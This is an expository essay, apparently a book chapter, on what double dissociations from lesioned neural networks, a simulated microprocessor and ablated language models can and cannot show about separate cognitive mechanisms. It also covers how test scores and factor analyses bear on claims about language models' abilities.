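Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, studied this kind of chance variation. Some patients are better at regular forms such as "houses", and others at irregular ones such as "mice". Psychologists have taken this as evidence that people apply a rule to regular words and use a different mechanism for exceptions. Juola and Plunkett trained a network with a single layer of 200 hidden units, the units between input and output, to produce both regular and irregular plurals and past tenses. They then made 1,065 damaged versions of one trained network, removing a random 3 per cent of the connections in each.

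The amount of damage was always the same, but its effects varied. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, with most lesions doing moderate harm and a few doing very little or a great deal. Scores on different classes of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions did little harm to regular verbs but ruined irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Someone who saw only one network of each kind might have inferred two mechanisms, although all the words went through the same layer of units.

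Juola and Plunkett suggest that something similar happens in medicine, because doctors write up unusual patients rather than typical ones. Suppose that one injury in 200 spares regular words and ruins irregular ones, and another one in 200 does the opposite. Among 1,065 injuries there would be about five of each. A journal that published only those ten cases would mislead its readers about how the system usually breaks down.

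Some features of the experiment probably made these extremes easier to find. Before any damage, the network got only 20 of its 26 irregular nouns right, so losing three or four of those would lower its score by 15 to 20% and look like a substantial deficit. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Even so, they had difficulty finding extreme opposite cases in the comparison between regular and irregular verbs, which matters most to the past-tense debate. Other lesions left the network better at irregular verbs than at regular ones, but the difference was less extreme.

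An experimenter can guard against this kind of chance result more easily than a doctor can. If a lesion seems to impair only one task, the experimenter can test it again on new examples of both tasks and compare it with many random lesions of the same size. A difference that recurs on the new examples and is rare among the random lesions is unlikely to be due to the choice of test items or the amount of damage.

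### Larger networks

Before Juola and Plunkett's experiment, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued that double dissociations in artificial networks may result from the networks' small size. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight-digit strings of ones and zeros, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. There were 224 regular strings and 32 exceptions.

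Removing one particular connection made the network wrong on 0.4 per cent of the regular strings and 50 per cent of the exceptions. Removing a different connection made it wrong on 41.5 per cent of the regular strings and none of the exceptions. Together, these results form a double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater found that a few units and connections had a large influence on the output, although they could not identify a separate function for any of them.

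Bullinaria later described how to check for this. An output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units. The contribution of hidden unit $j$ is its activity $a_j$ multiplied by the weight $w_j$ of its connection to the output unit. Its share of the total is

$$C_j = \frac{w_j a_j}{\sum_k w_k a_k}$$

Suppose there are only three contributions, 6, −5 and 2. They add up to 3, so the share of the first is 6/3, or 2. If a lesion removes the first contribution, the total falls to −3 and the output may switch from one to zero. Bullinaria found many contributions larger than the total they belonged to in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in a network with 100 hidden units trained on the same task.

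When every contribution is small, removing a random half of them roughly halves the total. Suppose a correct answer requires a total of at least 2.2, and after training the total is 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. The lesion reduces these totals to about 5 and 2, so the network still gets the regular item right but fails on the irregular one. Random damage therefore produces a single dissociation, because the items the network learned less securely fail first. Bullinaria and Chater (1995) found that the opposite dissociation disappeared as they made the networks larger and spread the processing over more units.

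Bullinaria's explanation is persuasive for the networks he tested, but a large network may still show these effects. He found that, to avoid them, a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for its task. Juola and Plunkett's 200 units may not have been enough for more than 3,000 inflected words, and they do not report how much each unit contributed. Bullinaria's argument also assumes that the damage is random. Researchers who study language models often find and remove the neurons that matter most to a task, as Han and colleagues did, and this can have a large effect even if most neurons contribute very little.

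Bullinaria also found an exception to his rule. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and showed it the irregular items more often. Frequent training makes an item more resistant to damage, which can compensate for its irregularity. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. He could produce a true crossover by combining the removal of hidden units with the removal of connections. The proof that a single quantity cannot produce a crossover still holds, because the two kinds of damage affect the items at different rates.

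The exception needs a careful balance of frequency and regularity, so it may be rare. But irregular words that people seldom use tend to become regular or disappear, and the ones that survive are often very common. A researcher who compares "went" with a rare regular verb may therefore be measuring the effects of frequency as well as regularity.

Random lesions can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine an arithmetic network of 400 units, in which 100 serve only long multiplication, 100 serve only long division, and 200 serve both. Removing 10 units at random has about a 5 per cent chance of sparing all the division-only units, and removing 40 has a chance of less than one in 100,000. Random damage large enough to impair one operation would almost always affect the other too, so the experimenter would see no double dissociation despite the separate modules.

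### A chip that runs three games

Networks learn their own internal organisation, so even the people who build them may disagree about what a group of units does. An engineered device is a clearer test case because its organisation is known. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis damaged a simple electrical system step by step and argued that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules.

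Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a much larger test of the same kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these affected only Donkey Kong and others only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. By the simplest neuropsychological argument, the chip would have a Donkey Kong module and a Space Invaders module.

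The chip has no parts dedicated to particular games, and its designers did not have these games in mind. Its transistors form circuits that carry out small operations, such as adding two binary digits, which any program can use. Removing a transistor can stop one game but not another because only the first needs the spoiled operation to start. If Jonas and Kording had tested a fourth game, it would probably have needed some of the "Donkey Kong transistors" too.

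The chip does have specialised parts, including a unit for arithmetic and registers that hold numbers. The games are poor tests for finding them because each game combines many operations. Very short programs, one that only adds and another that only moves a number from one place to another, would give the experimenter a much better chance. Similarly, "arithmetic" or "social reasoning" may be a natural category for the people who write tests for language models without corresponding to any division inside the model.

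The comparison has a limit. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mostly in their programs, which the chip reads from memory, so nobody should expect to find the difference in the transistors. A trained network stores much of what it has learned in its connections, and could therefore develop parts for particular domains in a way that a general-purpose processor could not.

### Networks that do specialise

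Some networks have developed such parts. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one network on 20 simple tasks that involve abilities such as remembering, comparing and holding back a response. In two of the tasks, the network receives two streams of evidence at once and has to base its decision on the one that a rule signal indicates, while ignoring the other.

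After training, one group of units was active mainly when the first stream mattered and another mainly when the second did. A third group took part in both tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed the first group, the network could no longer make decisions based on the first stream but could still use the second. Removing the second group had the opposite effect. The original design had not reserved these units for either task.

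The two groups show a double dissociation because each contains machinery that one task needs and the other does not, which is much the reason a neuropsychologist would give. But it would be hasty to call the groups faculties, because the two tasks require the same kind of decision and differ only in which evidence is relevant. Yang and colleagues describe the clusters in their network as specialised for cognitive processes, which several tasks may share.

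Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found what looks more like a division between domains. They trained a network to recognise both individual faces and kinds of object. They then measured how much each task depended on each of the network's filters, which are sets of units that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of an image. Removing the filters most important for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those most important for objects did the reverse.

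The network may have divided the work because the two tasks seem to need different visual features. Networks trained only to recognise objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. The separation was a matter of degree, however, and it varied when Dobs and colleagues tried other visual categories. Han and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that modular organisation can emerge from training alone.

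In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman (2025) tested whether a network's wiring predicts this kind of specialisation. They joined two small networks by a limited number of connections and gave each an image of a different digit. The networks had to combine information from both images to solve a task. Béna and Goodman could vary the number of connections and measure how far each network specialised in its own digit.

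Separate wiring did not generally produce separate functions. Specialisation was most likely when resources such as units and connections were very scarce, and it appeared only when the two inputs varied independently enough for a division of labour to be useful. It could also change as the networks exchanged information while processing a single pair of images. The experiment used toy networks, so we can learn little from its exact thresholds about a model with billions of connections. But it is a good reason not to treat separate wiring as proof of a division of labour. Conversely, functions separated in Dobs and colleagues' network even though its designers had not built in separate wiring.

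A double dissociation looks much the same in Plaut's reading network, in the microprocessor and in the network that recognises faces. If the result holds up when repeated, it is good evidence that the two parts contribute unequally to the two tasks. But the two pairs of scores do not show what the parts do, which may be producing and correcting a rough meaning, adding binary digits or recognising faces. To find out, researchers have to damage the same parts and test the system on other tasks, or examine what those parts do in the undamaged system.

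## What test scores alone can show about a language model

Most claims about the abilities of language models rest on test scores, because anyone can put questions to a model but few people can damage its parts or record what they do. The best known is that models are good at language and worse at thinking. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a gap between formal and functional linguistic competence, and suggests that models may need separate mechanisms for the two.

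### Formal and functional competence

Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. People who have it use "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, and it depends on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four of these: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and social reasoning.

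The evidence for formal competence includes BLiMP, which tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, passed 86 per cent of the items, compared with 89 per cent for people. Functional competence was less consistent. GPT-3 did well at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and a model could write that Arthur doesn't own a dog and then that the dog is brown. Models could also handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics is better too.

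The evidence for separate mechanisms comes mostly from studies of people. Some patients with severe aphasia can still play chess or, like Varley's three men, do arithmetic, and the brain's language network responds to sentences but not to arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that uses language as people do will need similarly separate mechanisms, which engineers might build in or training might produce. They call part of this speculation and acknowledge that a system without separate mechanisms could in principle behave the same way.

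The reviewed scores show only a single dissociation, in which models handle grammar well but reason poorly. A written test probably could not reveal the opposite case, a model that reasons well but cannot cope with grammar. A patient with aphasia can be tested without words, for example with a chessboard, but a model that takes only text and cannot parse the question will fail the reasoning test too. We should therefore expect to find only one half of the double dissociation if reading the question is an early stage in answering it, whether or not the model has a separate faculty for reasoning.

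### A gap that has narrowed

Many of the failures in the 2024 paper come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and models have improved much since then. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that models now exceed average human accuracy on so many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks.

Social reasoning has improved too, though unevenly. In a false-belief story, one character moves an object while another is away, and the reader has to say where the absent character thinks it is. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study in which models fell below chance once the researchers added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave false-belief stories to 54 open-weight models (ones anyone can download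 and run). The models averaged 77.2 per cent and people 98.3 per cent, but seven of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) matched or beat the human average. The 54 models did much worse than people on the check questions that went with the stories (29.6 against 67.3 per cent), so a right answer to the main question may not mean that a model has followed the whole story. Hou and colleagues did not test closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the best of these may well do better.

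If a model's functional scores caught up completely with its formal ones, researchers could not tell from the scores alone how this had happened. The model might have developed separate mechanisms, or improved a single mechanism until it could handle both kinds of test. It might also pass its sums to a calculator program, which would then account for part of its score. Mahowald and colleagues would be wrong about the need for separate mechanisms if some model did equally well on both kinds of test without them. But researchers could discover this only by looking inside the model, which some have begun to do by comparing circuits.

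### Two models with opposite scores

Even a perfect double dissociation between two models would leave the main question open. Here are invented scores for two models on word problems like the one about Weng's pay:

| | Forms the right expression | Calculates an expression it is given | Solves the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Model Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Suppose formulation and calculation belong to separate faculties, each of which serves many other tasks. X has a good faculty for formulation, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a poor one for calculation, which succeeds 30% of the time. It needs both to solve a word problem, so if its failures at the two are unrelated, it will solve 24% of the problems (0.8 × 0.3).

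Suppose instead that formulation and calculation are successive stages of a computation that the model uses only for word problems. X forms the right expression for 80 out of 100 problems and calculates three in ten of those correctly, so it again solves 24. Y forms the right expression for only 30 problems but calculates eight in ten of those correctly, so it also solves 24. Both accounts predict every number in the table, so the table gives no evidence for one over the other.

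As with patients, the crossover rules out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single shared capacity, but they could still draw unevenly on the same modules. Models X and Y may also have different parts.

Results for individual problems would be more informative. Given its scores on the two subtasks, X could solve anywhere from 10 to 30 of the 100 problems. It would solve 30 if it formed the right expression for every problem it could calculate, and 10 if it could calculate all 20 of the problems it failed to formulate. A result near 30 would suggest that the same problems cause trouble at both steps. The two steps might share a mechanism, or long stories might just tend to contain awkward numbers.

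Y's wrong answers could be evidence about whether formulation comes before calculation. When asked only for an expression for Weng's pay, Y might forget to convert minutes into hours and give 12 × 50. If it then answers the whole problem with 600 dollars, it has calculated correctly from the wrong expression, as we would expect if calculation uses the output of formulation. If this happened on most of the problems Y got wrong, it would be good evidence for successive stages. If Y often gave the right pay but the wrong expression, that would be evidence against successive stages, as K.F.'s case was in research on memory. But Y might also do this if it could form the expression and had trouble only with the instruction to write it down.

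Similar evidence could help identify a faculty. If X makes the same mistakes with the same numbers in restaurant bills and dates, both tasks probably rely on the same faulty process. That process could be something other than calculation, such as how X represents numbers when it reads them.

### Difficulty, ceilings and format

Real scores are harder to compare than invented ones. Someone who guesses on BLiMP will be right half the time, whereas someone who guesses the answer to a word problem will almost never be right. A common correction for guessing turns the 86 per cent on BLiMP into

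$$\frac{0.86 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.72$$

and the human score of 89 per cent into 0.78. These numbers are fairer to set beside a score on word problems, but they do not show that the two tests are equally hard. If they are not, a gap between them may be a resource artefact.

Human scores are not much help in matching the difficulty of tests for models, because two tests that people find equally hard may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. When Hou and colleagues asked for nine digits in their original order, models were right 75.0 per cent of the time and people 32.7 per cent. When they asked for three digits in reverse order, models were right 61.1 per cent of the time and people 96.1 per cent. People find the long list much harder because they have to remember it. The models still had the list in their input, and did worse on reversal.

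A ceiling can make a shared ability look like two independent ones. Suppose one general improvement in a model raises its grammar score from 98 to 99 per cent and its reasoning score from 40 to 90. The grammar score had almost no room to rise, so reasoning appears to have improved by itself. A ceiling also hides differences between models. In one presentation of the false-belief stories, 34 of Hou and colleagues' 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, so the test could not rank those 34. When the same stories were presented another way, only 16 models had perfect scores.

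The format of the answers can produce an apparent dissociation between knowing something and knowing that one knows it. In another of Hou and colleagues' tests, models judged whether strings of letters followed an artificial grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma3 27B, always bet low even though it got 86.7 per cent of its judgements right. Hou and colleagues then retested 51 of the models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels to see whether the choices followed the amounts. Thirty models picked the same letter at least nine times out of ten, whichever amount it stood for, so most of the apparent failure to bet sensibly was a preference for a label.

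### Auxiliary demands

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A child may know the answer to a question but fail a test because the question is confusing or requires remembering too much at once. They call such obstacles auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish these demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sum into a story adds the auxiliary demand of understanding the story.

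Hu and Frank compared ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They tested grammar by comparing the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and by asking the model which sentence was more grammatical. They also tested word prediction in both ways. They tested reasoning by letting the model write its own answer and by comparing the probabilities it gave to supplied answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is 3 dollars, but the right answer is 1.50 dollars.

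Models generally did better when the demands were lower, and higher demands tended to reduce smaller models' scores more. The link with size was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and problems with patterns of digits, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Some small models scored close to chance when asked which sentence was grammatical, but did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. In one model they followed through training, abilities showed up earlier on the tests with lower demands.

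Researchers often test formal competence, such as grammar, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns, and functional competence, such as reasoning, by reading the answers it writes. Part of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from the different methods. If larger models cope better with the extra demands of writing an answer, the gap would shrink with size even if their reasoning had not improved relative to their grammar.

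The gap between models' performance on form and on meaning is unlikely to be only a result of the test method. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared output probabilities and also examined the models' activations, and found that models did better on form by both measures. But the two measures did not agree in general. Training models to follow instructions improved their outputs without much changing what the researchers could detect in the activations, which suggests that even direct comparisons of probability can misjudge what a model has learned. Examining activations can also mislead, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

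Forced choice is not always easier for models than producing an answer. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at producing answers, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting. Choosing the right answer may also be a lower standard than the one researchers apply to children. According to *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026), researchers traditionally count a child as having acquired a form only when the child produces it in at least 90 per cent of the places that require it.

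A more recent study of confidence shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Hou and colleagues asked models to answer general-knowledge questions and say how confident they were. They then calculated the chance that a model would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure of confidence scores 0.5. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. In the 41 models that allowed a good comparison, stated confidence scored only 0.569, while the probabilities the models gave to the answers scored 0.763 on the same questions. These models had information about which answers were likely to be right but did not put it into their reports, so a test of stated confidence alone can make them seem to lack self-knowledge.

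Comparing a model's scores on two kinds of test cannot always show whether it has two separate abilities. Take a model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.05, "is" 0.02 and "in" 0.3. It passes a test of choosing between the two verbs, because it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". But if it always writes the most probable word, it will write "in" and fail a test of production. The reverse cannot happen, because a model that writes "are" must have given it a higher probability than any other word, including "is". Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set out to test whether comprehension and production dissociate in models as reading and writing do in patients, but abandoned the attempt partly because half of the double dissociation was impossible by definition. The two scores also tended to rise and fall together because both depended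 on the probability of the right word.

### Correlations across many models

Some researchers have looked for the structure of abilities in the scores of many models at once. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may depend on the same ability. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, explains such correlations by means of a few unobserved quantities called factors. With a single factor, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

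$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the factor does not explain. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale and the unexplained parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their $\lambda$s. Tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

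Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the prediction of ordinary text). BLiMP was grouped under language modelling and mathematics under reasoning, which looks rather like the division between formal and functional competence. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and by the usual statistical measures the three factors fitted the data poorly.

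One of their results resembles a double dissociation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language-modelling factor, with correlations of 0.44 and −0.50. A single change could still produce both effects, just as greater caution in a recognition test raises one score and lowers the other. A model that has learned to answer questions may be less likely to continue a text as its author would have.

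A larger study found much less division. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-duplicates from a collection of 3,862 models and analysed the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. They expected four groups of abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that arrangement did not yield a sensible solution. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

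Correlated test scores do not show that models have one general mechanism. For example, developers could build three models with entirely separate parts for grammar and arithmetic, and give the larger models more of both. The small model might score 60 on grammar and 20 on arithmetic, the medium one 75 and 50, and the large one 90 and 80. The two tests would then correlate perfectly because of the difference in size, and a single factor would describe the scores. But a lesion in any of these models could still destroy arithmetic and leave grammar intact.

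Researchers could also mistake one mechanism for two. If every model used the same mechanism for both tasks, but some developers trained on more mathematics and others on more novels, the scores might fall into two factors that reflect differences in training. Correlations across models depend on how the models differ, so they can't reveal what all the models share, including any division into separate parts.

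Size seems to explain much of the general factor. Kearns argues that factor models leave out size, the best-known influence on language models' scores, and so often measure size when they are supposed to measure ability. When he accounted for size separately in a model of the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. In Hou and colleagues' data, the main dimension had a correlation of 0.797 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But they still found two dimensions after removing the effect of size, so size is not the whole explanation.

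Hou and colleagues also tested whether the categories that psychologists use, such as working memory and social reasoning, help predict the scores of new models. They estimated a model family's score on one task from its general level on the others, then added its scores on other tasks in the same category to the prediction. This reduced the error by only 3 per cent, and the uncertainty range included no improvement. About 15 per cent of all the ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well. Hou and colleagues caution that this does not show the categories are no more meaningful than random ones. But their simulations suggest that the comparison with random groupings would usually have picked out the right categories if these were as distinct in models as they appear to be in people.

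Factor analyses of test scores are not always meant as claims about mechanisms. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for instance, states that its analogy between models taking benchmarks and people taking intelligence tests is mathematical, not cognitive. Factors can still be useful for choosing which tests to run or predicting how a new model will score, even if they do not correspond to parts of a model.

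### Human effects without human mechanisms

The names of tests can also be misleading. Psychologists treat a test as a measure of working memory in people because they have reasons to think that people need working memory to do the task, but a model may be able to do it in another way. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that models might reproduce human behaviour without having the mental constructs that an experiment was designed to test.

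In a standard memory test, the experimenter reads out the same list of 16 words five times, and after each reading people recall as many as they can. In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people recalled about 7 words on the first attempt and gained about 1.5 with each repetition. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt and did not improve. The list was still in their input, so their scores are very weak evidence about learning or retention. If a model did badly on this test and well on a reasoning test, calling the result a dissociation between memory and reasoning would assume that the first test measures memory in models.

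Even when a model shows the same effect as people, its errors may be different, so reporting only the direction of an effect can make models look more human than they are. In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each is the same as the letter two places earlier. Both people and models are more likely to say yes by mistake when the letter matches one at a nearby position. But models also said yes to 32.8 per cent of letters that matched neither the letter two places earlier nor one at a nearby position, against 7.1 per cent for people. In the Stroop task, where participants name a colour and ignore a conflicting word, the conflict reduced human accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent and model accuracy from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent.

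Shah and colleagues think behavioural evidence is more persuasive when a model matches people on a wide range of related effects, particularly in the conditions that distinguish one theory from another. This is reasonable, because an accidental resemblance is less likely to hold across many different tests. They also recommend comparing models that differ in known ways and disrupting parts of a model to see whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. For instance, if a model holds recent letters in a working memory, removing some part of the model should impair its performance on the 2-back task and on other tasks that require holding recent material.

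## Damaging parts of a language model

Researchers who damage a language model can choose which part to damage, know how well the model did before, and undo the damage afterwards. They still have to decide which of its many thousands of units to damage and what to replace the removed activity with. A poor choice of either can produce a deficit that reveals little about how the model normally works.

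### Units that respond to language

To find the language network in a person's brain, neuroscientists compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the same person reads strings of made-up words. The tissue that responds more to sentences counts as the network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 240 such sentences and 240 such strings to 18 language models and ranked the models' units by

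$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average size of a unit's activity for sentences and for made-up words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. If a unit averages 3 for sentences and 2.5 for made-up words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, its $t$ is about 5.5. The units with the highest values, at most 1 per cent of the total, served as the model's language network.

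A unit here is one entry of the residual stream as it leaves a layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and a 4,096-entry stream has 131,072 units. Each entry is the sum of what components have written to it so far, and ablating it removes that sum. The ablation blocks communication between components through that entry but leaves the components intact, so it cannot show which of them perform the computation.

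AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated these units in ten of the models and tested them on BLiMP and two other language benchmarks. These are the BLiMP scores of four models, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units ablated | Top 1% of language units ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 81.1 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 80.4 | 75.8 | 55.4 | 80.0 |
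| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.9 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 83.4 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 81.6 |

In all ten models, ablating the top 1 per cent of language units lowered the average score on the three benchmarks more than ablating a random 1 per cent. Mistral 7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after a random lesion, but after the language lesion it just repeated "fool".

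These units clearly matter to language, but the experiment cannot show that they matter only to language. Varley's three patients could do sums on paper without understanding "The man killed the lion", whereas a text-only model receives both sums and sentences as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task, as we would expect if every task begins with reading the question. In the intact models, the units responded more to ordinary sentences than to equations or computer code, but they could still be necessary for arithmetic.

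### What replaces the lost activity

Michael Hanna and colleagues, who have compared the circuits that models use for grammar and for reasoning, object that outlier neurons and zero-ablation could explain the deficit. An outlier is a unit with far larger activity than most others. The ranking by $t$ does not exclude outliers, because $t$ does not depend on the scale of a unit's activity. A unit that averages 300 for sentences and 250 for made-up words, with a standard deviation of 100, has the same $t$ as the unit that averages 3 and 2.5, but setting it to zero disturbs the model far more.

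AlKhamissi and colleagues do not state what value they gave to the ablated units, and the value can make a large difference. Suppose that a unit's activity is 52 after "the keys" and 48 after "the key". A later component subtracts 50 and favours "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. An experimenter can lesion the unit in three ways while the model reads "the keys":

| Replacement | Activity | After subtracting 50 | Effect |
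|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | +2 | Favours "are" |
| Zero | 0 | −50 | Favours "is" very strongly |
| Average over many inputs | 50 | 0 | Favours neither |
| Value from the run on "the key" | 48 | −2 | Favours "is" |

Zeroing the unit removes the information that the noun is plural, but it also sends a signal 25 times stronger than any the later component normally receives. If the components that do arithmetic also depend on this unit staying near 50, zeroing it will disrupt them too, even though the unit carries no information about arithmetic. The lesion would then look like damage to a general mechanism.

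Substituting the average avoids most of this, although the average in the example is 50, an activity the unit never has. Patching in the value from another run keeps the unit within its normal range, but can only detect the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs.

One of AlKhamissi and colleagues' controls gives the objection some support. In Gemma 2B, ablating a random 0.5 per cent of the units left the BLiMP score at 80.9, but ablating a random 1 per cent lowered it to 72.2. Each score is an average of three random lesions. If two of the three larger lesions did as little harm as the smaller ones, the third must have lowered the score to about 55, close to the 56.3 that followed the smallest language lesion. The same calculation for SyntaxGym, another test of grammar, gives about 39, compared with 38 after the smallest language lesion. One random lesion may therefore have hit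 a unit on which the whole model depended. That unit would not have been especially selective for language, because the random lesions excluded the units in the language lesion.

In Llama 3.1 8B, however, performance fell gradually as more language units were removed. The average score on the three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 75.4 with 163 units removed, to 68.8 with 655, and to 55.9 with 1,310. If a single outlier were responsible, removing it would probably have caused most of the drop at once. Outliers may therefore explain much of the result in Gemma 2B but less of it in Llama. Repeating the lesions, but replacing the units' activity with average activity instead of removing it, would test this directly.

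### Units for reasoning and for other minds

The human brain has a network that responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whatever their subject, and another that responds when people think about what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for counterparts of both in ten models trained to follow instructions. To find reasoning units, they compared how units responded to sums using numbers between 100 and 200 and to sums using numbers up to 20. To find social units, they compared responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about out-of-date photographs, maps and the like. They then ablated the top 1 per cent of units from each comparison, and counted three of the ten models as having specialised reasoning units and four as having specialised social units.

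Even the positive cases are doubtful. If a model uses its reasoning units for demanding problems, ablating them should lower scores most on the hardest ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite Phi-3.5-Mini as one of the models with this pattern, but its scores on a multiple-choice mathematics test fell by 14 points at the easiest level and by less than 5 at the hardest. Scores on the hardest problems may have had less room to fall, since the intact model got only 31.9 per cent of them right and guessing would get 25. Two of the other models scored about 25 and 28 per cent overall before any damage, so ablation could hardly have lowered their scores.

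The social test used false-belief stories and true-belief versions in which the character sees the object move. Each question had two possible answers.

| Model and lesion | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, intact | 81.0 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, social units | 64.5 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random units | 76.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, intact | 50.7 | 86.4 | 68.5 |
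| Phi-3.5-Mini, social units | 17.8 | 98.5 | 58.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, random units | 17.8 | 96.9 | 57.3 |

Llama got worse at false-belief questions and no worse at true-belief ones. This looks like a selective loss, but Phi's scores suggest another explanation. A model that always names the object's real location will get every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Both of Phi's lesions pushed it towards that answer, so it did better than before on true-belief questions and far worse on false-belief ones. The lesion of social units may have had some of the same effect on Llama. Its average score across the two kinds of question was only 2.6 points lower with that lesion than with random lesions.

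AlKhamissi and colleagues did not report language scores after the reasoning and social lesions, so their results don't show whether a model can lose reasoning and keep its grammar. This is the half of the double dissociation that a text-only model could show.

### Two studies of artificial aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce in language models two kinds of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia say little, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* reports that damaging different units produces models with impairments like these.

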